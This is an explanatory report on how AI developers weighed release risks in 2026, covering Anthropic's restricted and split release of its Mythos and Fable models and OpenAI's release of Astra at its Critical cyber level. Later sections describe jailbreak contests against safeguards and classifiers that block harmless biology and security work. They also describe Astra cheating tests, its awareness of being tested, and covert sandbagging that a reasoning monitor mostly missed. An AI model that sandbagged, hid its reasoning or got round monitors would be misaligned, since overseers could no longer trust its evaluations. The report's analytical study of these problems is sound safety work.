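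Totals also don't show how the gains and risks are distributed. If 100 million people share the $5 billion, each gains $50 a year. If all 8 billion people bear the risk equally, each faces 40 cents of expected harm a year. The gain per person is much larger, but the other 7.9 billion people get nothing in return for the risk, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it. Economists sometimes defend such trades by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers. Developers don't pay this compensation, which would come to about $3.16 billion a year here.

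### The case for and against extra caution

To allow for all this, a developer might release a model only if its benefits are at least three times the expected harm. The biology model would fail this test today, because it would need $9.6 billion of benefits. With the safeguard, it would need $4.8 billion and would just pass.

The strongest reason for a margin is that a company that considers many releases and goes ahead with those that look best will tend to pick ones whose benefits it has overestimated or whose risks it has missed. thezvi makes a related argument for fixed rules, that companies should expect to rationalise when rushing to launch. He wants them to honour a threshold even when they have come to think a particular model shouldn't count.

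He also gives the best argument against rigid rules, which is that a company that can never relax a rule will be afraid to write a strict one. He would allow changes but demand much better evidence for them, particularly when a launch is waiting. He no longer reads the policies literally. He would expect Anthropic or OpenAI to find a way around the rule if a harmless model technically crossed a threshold, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed one even if it fell just short.

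Withholding a capability can also lead to deaths, since some patients might have lived if it had sped up drug discovery. Those deaths matter as much as deaths from an attack, even though no one can identify the patients. Requiring benefits to exceed risks by a margin of three also has no principled basis, and a company could defend two or ten equally well.

These objections are strongest against long delays and permanent bans, and much weaker against a delay of a few weeks to finish a safeguard that staff are already building.

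### The unilateralist's curse

Caution matters more when several developers can each release a dangerous capability on their own. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If many well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, whoever takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its value.

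Suppose that releasing a capability would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates the net value of release honestly but with random error, and releases the capability if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single developer has about a 16% chance of releasing it. With five developers whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

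None of the five has to be greedy or careless for this to happen. The decision simply passes to the most optimistic of them.

If the five pooled their judgments, they would release the capability only 3% of the time by majority vote and about 1% of the time by averaging their estimates. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend deliberating together where possible. Otherwise, each party can correct for the curse by requiring a more favourable estimate before acting.

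To bring the group's chance of a mistake back down to 16%, each of the five would have to release only if its estimate was at least 0.8 standard deviations above zero. Each company would then miss some good launches, but the public would rarely miss out on a beneficial capability. If a different capability really was beneficial by one standard deviation, at least one of the five would still release it more than 98% of the time.

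Real developers' errors are correlated because the companies hire each other's staff, read the same research and often use similar tests. Five companies therefore behave more like two or three separate judges. If their errors were identical, the probability would fall back to 16%. But shared errors are also dangerous, because the companies could all be wrong at once and nobody would notice.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of five reviewers can block a release that would do good, the same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one will. This is a reason to be careful about giving every committee, trust and agency its own veto, and to prefer a single decision that draws on all their judgments.

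A company can also learn from its rivals' decisions not to release a capability. If four capable rivals have considered releasing it and declined, the company's own favourable estimate is more likely to be wrong.

### How medicine and pathogen research weigh benefits

Drug regulators make similar decisions, but the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. Since 1962, US law has required a company to show with well-controlled studies that a new drug works before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration then compares benefits and risks in a structured table. Its reviewers describe how serious the disease is, what existing treatments can do, what benefit the drug adds, and how doctors could manage its dangers. For each entry, they record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions.

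The FDA still allows some dangerous drugs. In 2004 it approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis, and the manufacturers withdrew it three months later after patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. The FDA allowed the drug back in 2006 for patients enrolled in a monitoring programme, because trials had shown how much it helped patients and the FDA could compare that benefit with a known risk.

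AI developers can't gather comparable evidence about catastrophes. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that the probability of that reaction is below 1 in 1,000. By the same method, the developer of the biology model would need about 9,600 years on the market without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the added risk was below its break-even level. Unlike patients offered a drug, people also can't opt out of the risk of a pandemic.

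To measure benefits, a developer could lend a model to 50 laboratories for a month, withhold it from 50 similar ones, and compare how fast the two groups worked. No AI developer's release policy requires a trial like this. Evidence requirements can be too cautious, however. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that the FDA's usual standard of evidence was too strict for deadly diseases with no good treatment, such as pancreatic cancer. They would set the standard according to how much patients lose by waiting.

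Research on dangerous pathogens is a closer comparison because an accident could harm people outside the laboratory. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It commissioned a study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which estimated many of the risks in numbers but described the benefits in words. AI developers also have to find a way to compare risks estimated in numbers with benefits described in words.

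The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review for the riskiest proposals. To get federal money, researchers had to meet eight criteria, including that the potential benefits to society justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The requirement to rule out safer methods would be a valuable addition to AI policies. The developer of the biology model would have to explain why waiting three months, or releasing the model only to vetted laboratories, wouldn't achieve almost as much good.

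The system had large gaps, because it covered only federally funded research and, as the Government Accountability Office found in 2023, the department hadn't made clear which proposals needed the review. In May 2025 a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until a new policy was ready. In a little over ten years, the government had paused the research, switched to weighing its risks and benefits, and then paused it again, so even a formal test with written criteria didn't settle how much risk the public would accept.

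### Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test"

Anthropic is the only major developer to have published a general verdict of this kind. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It argued that the risks from its models are low and that its place at the frontier allows it to do useful things for the world, such as developing safety practices that others can copy.

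The conclusion may well be right. If the models add 1 in 100,000 per decade to the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $16 million a year, and Anthropic's work almost certainly does more good than that. But "low" could also describe 1 in 1,000 per decade. The expected harm would then be $1.6 billion a year, and Anthropic would need to estimate its benefits to show that they were larger. Without either figure, readers can't check the comparison.

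The evidence behind the first premise was uneven. METR found that the "very low" rating for automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests to measure. Anthropic also didn't know, when it reached its verdict, about the contractors using its models without biological filters, a gap that The Next Web dates from May 2025 to April 2026.

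Anthropic also said that its ratings held for the whole industry, but only if every developer had models and practices like its own, an assumption that makes the industry look safer than it is.

Anthropic treats the effects of competition unevenly. It counts the good it can do at the frontier as a benefit, but treats speeding up other developers only as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that the risks are low. Both effects come from the same decision to compete, so if one is too uncertain to count, the other probably is too.

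The verdict is a complete sentence in the executive summary, but in the section devoted to the determination, Anthropic put "while" in front of the claim and never added the qualification that should follow. This is probably an editing slip, though a strange one in the sentence that justifies the company's work.

A more serious weakness is that Anthropic doesn't compare its decisions with slower or narrower alternatives. The benefits of releasing each model could outweigh the risks even if waiting another three months would have been better every time.

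Anthropic reached the same verdict in August 2026, despite its higher rating for misalignment. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had also become less confident in its finding that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. Anthropic may have weighed both sides sensibly and found that the benefits were still larger, but the evidence is equally consistent with a test that it would pass at any level of risk it was likely to report.

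thezvi sees both sides of the argument and thinks much depends on how Anthropic will behave in future. The benefits it claims come largely from being in a position to do good later, for instance by warning governments or stopping when a model is too dangerous. If it uses that position well, the verdict may prove correct. If competition prevents it from doing so, most of the claimed benefit disappears, while the risks it has already taken remain.

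Anthropic could make the verdict much easier to check by publishing the best alternative it rejected and a break-even probability for each major danger, meaning the probability at which the expected harm would equal the benefits. Neither would reveal anything useful to a weapons maker. Biologists and security experts could then say whether they thought the true risk was above or below the published figure, even if they couldn't agree on an estimate of their own.

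## Restricted release, then a split release: Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and decided not to sell it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Nine weeks later it released a slightly stronger model to everyone, with filters on the most dangerous subjects. The case resembles that of Lockpick, the hypothetical flaw-finding model, except that nobody knew the figures.

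### The tests behind the April decision

Anthropic suspected during training that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reports that the model solved all 35 of the company's practice hacking challenges in all ten attempts at each. This result shows only that the challenges have become too easy. The model also reproduced 83% of known flaws in open-source software from a short description, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

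The bigger change was in exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic turned the task into a formal test, Mythos Preview produced a full working attack about 71% of the time. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the figure overstates the danger to an ordinary Firefox user.

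Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that outside testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak security and nobody defending it. The model failed on a simulated industrial control system in April, but by June the UK's AI Security Institute had seen it complete an industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests that the April result understated what it could do.

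Anthropic also tried the model on real software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its programme for defenders, reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic withheld general release because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, and in April it had no filter it trusted to tell them apart.

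### A decision that the policy didn't require

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy alone would have allowed Anthropic to release the model. Its main list of threats leaves out cyberattacks, and Anthropic found that catastrophic risk from the threats it does list remained low. Anthropic also found that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

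Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for meeting its legal duties. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, so it would cover the $50 billion cyberattack in the Lockpick example. Anthropic had outsiders test Mythos Preview for cyber risk, but it attributed the model's restricted release to the test results, not to a rule in this framework.

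Anthropic therefore restricted the release voluntarily and could have reversed the decision the next day without breaking its policy. The restriction shows that Anthropic will sometimes do more than its policy requires, even when it loses sales. It also shows that the policy failed to cover the most important danger in its first big test after the February rewrite.

No one had to write down how Mythos Preview's benefits compared with its risks, because the model came out between two Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment on how the model changed Anthropic's risk assessment.

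Restricting access also lowered one of the risk estimates. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of Mythos Preview causing serious harm on its own initiative "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic left out the ways the model might do such harm while working for customers, because so few outsiders had access to it. When Anthropic prepared the general release in June, it had to add two of these: sabotage of research at other AI companies and interference with decisions in major governments.

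### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. The company argued that other developers would soon have models like Mythos Preview, possibly without safeguards, and that the owners of important software should repair it before then.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic watched for misuse but didn't block suspicious requests, since a filter that stopped attackers would also have stopped much of the defensive work.

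Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, has been much slower to benefit. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found in it by 2 November:

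| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

More than half of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review, so some of them may be false alarms. But 94% of the flaws that the firms checked were real, so the model's accuracy is less of an obstacle than the work people have to do to confirm each flaw, write a fix and test it. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

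#### Whether the head start was long enough

Anthropic's count of patched flaws was 421 around the start of September and rose by 208 over the next two months, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them, even if no new reports arrived.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In September, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. If these estimates are even roughly right, the head start in open-source software was far shorter than the time needed for the work it was meant to allow.

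The head start still has value. Maintainers may fix the worst flaws first, and Anthropic says it probably undercounts patches because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Partners that own their code can also fix flaws faster than volunteers can.

Two security experts have questioned the numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the search for flaws but objected that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret. For many of its findings, it publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that anyone can use later to check when Anthropic recorded the flaw and that it hasn't changed its account, though not whether the flaw is serious.

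*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger. When the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, the ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. If the maintainers' ratings are right, counts of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings could be nearly twice as high as they should be. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

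In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for business customers, those customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model. Anthropic says the patching went faster largely because companies were repairing their own code. Having people free to do the repairs may matter more to defenders than having the strongest model.

### Choosing whom to protect

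Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by early June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access could advertise protection its competitors couldn't match. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, while Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic.

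Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This is a sensible way to spread the benefit. If the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in Linux, a small hospital that uses Linux is safer even without access to the model. But nobody has scanned the appointment system that the hospital paid a local firm to write, and when attackers get a similar model, that system may be the easiest way in. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

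It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this work. Until such a body exists, a private company decides which hospitals and banks get help first, and those it leaves out have nowhere to appeal. A wider release would have addressed the complaint about fairness, but each additional organisation would have given attackers another place to steal access.

### One model, two products

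On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners. They have the same weights but differ in their safeguards, chiefly a set of filters called classifiers.

Classifiers screen requests to Fable. If a user's request appears to involve cyberattacks, or almost anything in biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal unless they set up a substitute model. Other classifiers check for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model or to use Fable to build one. Approved defenders can use Mythos 5 without being blocked by the cybersecurity classifiers.

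In April, Anthropic had to choose one form of release for everything Mythos Preview could do. In June, the split release let it put the model's programming ability on general sale while keeping its hacking ability restricted.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows how much the public version holds back when its safeguards work, since Fable 5 then performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests:

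| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Find a flaw without hints and use it to overwrite memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Turn Firefox flaws into a full working attack | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

The gap is small for reproducing flaws but very large for exploiting them. This partly supports Schneier, who also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though Mythos did do better without hints. The gap also strengthens the case for the split release, because defenders can do much of their searching with Opus 4.8, and the ability withheld from the public is the one that would help attackers most.

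Biology had also become a reason for caution. In one exercise, Anthropic gave six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, 16 hours to plan a defence for rice against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three teams without such a specialist beat every team that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The result suggested that Mythos 5 could make up for missing expertise, though six teams are too few to prove much and nobody did the task without AI for comparison.

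#### What changed in one week

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. On 2 June it repeated that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June, in its launch announcement, Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

Anthropic spent more than a week building the safeguards. In April it had planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. By 5 June, outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts to defeat a version of the safeguards. Most likely, the work was nearly finished on 2 June and Anthropic hadn't yet decided that it was good enough. But the company didn't publish a standard in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether the last results met its requirements or it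 relaxed them.

### How well the safeguards held

The most serious failure would be a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all of a model's hacking abilities at once. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it hoped to detect and fix any jailbreak before criminals could use it widely.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Result |
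|---|---|---|
| Public contest, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private contest, 2,000 attempts | Fable 5 | No successes |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that exploited a Firefox flaw; it took five days to adapt to the launch version |
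| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; some steps of longer attacks after about two more days |

The contest results look the most impressive, but contestants worked under two restrictions that real criminals would not face. They couldn't automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back and try again, which makes its 5% figure more informative, though most of its tasks were simple.

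The institute's result is the most worrying. Its testers, the most successful of the outside attackers, made partial progress within about three days and were still working when Anthropic released the model. They warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how long they took, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak gives an attacker little, and that close monitoring would catch the rest. It began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which it said made the product less attractive to those customers. It also argued that the safeguards brought Fable's risk down to about that of models already on sale. This marginal-risk argument depends on the safeguards continuing to work, and it doesn't cover theft of the weights, which would give the thief Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that a determined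 state had a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards.

### What legitimate users lost

Anthropic said that the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It had deliberately made them broad because more precise ones would have delayed the release. Anthropic thus weighed earlier access for most users against giving some security and biology professionals a weaker model for their work, though it put no figures on either.

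The 5% includes requests that the safeguards were right to stop, so it isn't the share that Anthropic refused by mistake. It also hides large differences between users. Someone who plans holidays with Fable may never see an interruption, while a biologist may see one in most sessions.

The biologist also had the most to lose. Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The public version couldn't offer that help, and at launch Anthropic planned to give only a small number of researchers access without the biology filters. A filter that could tell vaccine research from weapons research might have reduced the loss, but Anthropic didn't have one it trusted.

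#### The government's suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but said this order did not follow a fair and transparent process.

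The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner. They had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If the blocked behaviour really was routine defensive work that any model could do, the change made the product worse and added almost no safety, and its main benefit may have been to satisfy the government.

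The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much vaguer test than whether a jailbreak helps attackers.

### Later versions of the split

Anthropic kept the split release and gradually gave more defenders access. In August it announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, with patching as one of the priorities (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). This partly addressed the bottleneck in patching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the same two forms of release. In October, security professionals became able to apply for three levels of access.

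Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, again describes a single underlying model, with a safeguarded version for the public and another for approved organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Restricting access began as an exception in April, but by November it was part of Anthropic's usual way of releasing its strongest models.

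### Model 2

In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, the stronger model that its staff were already using heavily.

The reported facts don't establish why Anthropic hasn't released Model 2. Anthropic may have thought it too dangerous to sell, as Axios' headline implied by pairing the unreleased model with rising risks. But the model may also cost too much to run for millions of customers, or Anthropic may have built it mainly to help train cheaper models. Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview is clearer, because the company named the dangerous ability and published the test results.

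Keeping Model 2 internal also means outside defenders can't use it. If Anthropic held it back because of its hacking ability, the reasoning behind Glasswing would suggest giving them access. If Anthropic did so for commercial reasons, the decision isn't an example of caution.

### Which steps are on the record

| Step | Documented | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Mythos Preview | Scores, including some failures | Details of most flaws, which could help attackers |
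| Withholding general release | The reason, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it | Who decided, when, and which alternatives they rejected |
| Estimating the benefit | Flaws found, reported and patched | Attacks prevented |
| Choosing partners | Launch partners' names and general criteria | How Anthropic chose between similar applicants |
| Judging Fable's safeguards ready | Results of attacks on them | The standard they had to meet |
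| Accepting the cost to users | Interruptions in fewer than 5% of sessions | How many of the interrupted requests were harmless |
| Suspending and restoring access | Dates and Anthropic's account | The government's full reasoning |
| Keeping Model 2 internal | Heavy use by staff and no plan for release | Whether danger was the reason |

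## Release at the Critical level: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its policy had no threshold for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did have one. In August 2026 OpenAI began to suspect that its next model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest level, and four weeks later Astra was on sale.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level |
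| 7 August | Announced this and paused some work on Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said it would rewrite the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Found that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 20 September | Stopped another training run after an agent reached the internet, then paused more work |
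| 1 October | Ended the second pause |
| 5 November | Launched GPT-6 Cyber |

### What the rule required

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets (systems with extra defences) given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

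OpenAI wrote this rule in April 2025, when it had no Critical model and no standard for the safeguards such a model would need. It therefore promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI promised to halt until it had specified the safeguards, so it could end a halt by writing a standard. The general requirement to minimise the risk sufficiently also applied.

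### From suspicion to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the suspicion the morning after the company formed it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet tighter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

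On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused, while others that met the new requirements continued.

This was not entirely due to the framework. OpenAI ordered the two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, and would have had reason to tighten its security even if Astra's hacking ability had been mediocre.

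OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it announced in one post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development but never halted all of it. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If the duty began with the formal finding on 1 September, OpenAI could argue that the necessary standard existed, since it had tightened its controls by then. If it began on 6 August, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had written that standard.

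The wording supports the later date, because the halt applies to models that have reached the threshold. For a model that OpenAI only expects to reach it, the framework calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution", which is close to what OpenAI did. But OpenAI chooses when to make the finding, so on this reading it can always prepare the safeguards first and never have to halt.

OpenAI comes closest to publishing a Critical standard in a short passage of its 1 September post. Safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain serious harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These goals are sensible, but OpenAI didn't specify a maximum failure rate or a test that a safeguard had to pass.

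### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Break through software resembling OpenAI's own internal defences | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
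| Complete a long attack scenario at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but this score is weaker evidence of its ability than it seems. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

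The most direct evidence came from long trials on widely used, hardened products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it broke out of a browser's protections, but the experts then found that the browser version tested lacked some of the public release's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

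This is alarming, but the definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's own trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security company that ran the last two tests in the table, saw Astra exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

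Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened", or given the model less time and computing power than OpenAI did. In either case, OpenAI could have defended a High rating but chose Critical. That choice is to its credit, although it had little downside by 1 September, because the company had already decided that the safeguards were ready and released the model two days later.

### Safeguards against attackers

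OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests. It added classifiers that block dangerous answers, as well as systems that look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. Astra refuses a wider range of security work for users whom OpenAI considers risky.

On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, which makes Astra's score more convincing.

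About 1 request in 12 still got through. If attempts were independent, ten tries would have a 59% chance of at least one success. But the test covered only the model's refusals, with the other layers switched off, so it can't show how often an attacker would get help from the released product.

Tests of the complete system were more reassuring. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which layer had blocked each request. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help developing attacks, and the company says it added defences against them. One part of this effort used about 200,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips.

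### Safeguards against the model itself

OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might break into systems without being asked to. OpenAI encrypted the model's stored weights, required new behaviour tests before staff could use Astra widely, and set up monitors that alert people who can stop the model's work.

In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby security systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of cases and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

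However, a model may behave better than usual when it notices it is being tested. In an overlapping set of simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test 8.83% of the time. The rate was 2.56% for Sol and 0.75% in the real work from which OpenAI drew the tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

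#### A harder model to monitor

OpenAI's monitors read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked both models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra obeyed in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol could without writing any reasoning.

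OpenAI then told each model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

This weakens the other results in the card. For example, OpenAI placed Astra below the High level for AI self-improvement partly because it solved 78% of a set of real research bugs, below the company's threshold. That conclusion assumes that Astra didn't deliberately underperform. OpenAI has no evidence that it did, and when OpenAI told Astra to carry out attacks in the cheating test, a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful one.

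In its 2025 framework, OpenAI planned for the possibility that a Critical model could undermine its safeguards. One planned response was to require a safety argument that held up anyway. OpenAI's published answer is that Astra is less inclined to misbehave than Sol and that monitoring is a second line of defence. That may be enough for a model with good intentions, but monitoring matters most if the behaviour tests were wrong about those intentions. The AI Security Institute couldn't settle the question either, because it had limited time and didn't finish testing Astra as an agent.

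### What the safeguards cost

With an overhead of roughly 20%, monitoring uses about a sixth of the total computing, slightly less than the fifth Constantin described. If running a model takes 100 units, monitoring adds 20, for a total of 120. OpenAI's overhead estimate covers its own training and evaluation. For Astra's public release, the company said only that monitoring had a "significant compute cost". According to eWeek, a spokesperson said customers would not pay for it directly.

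OpenAI warned that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex can sometimes review a flagged action and continue, but in software built on OpenAI's developer interface, the task stops.

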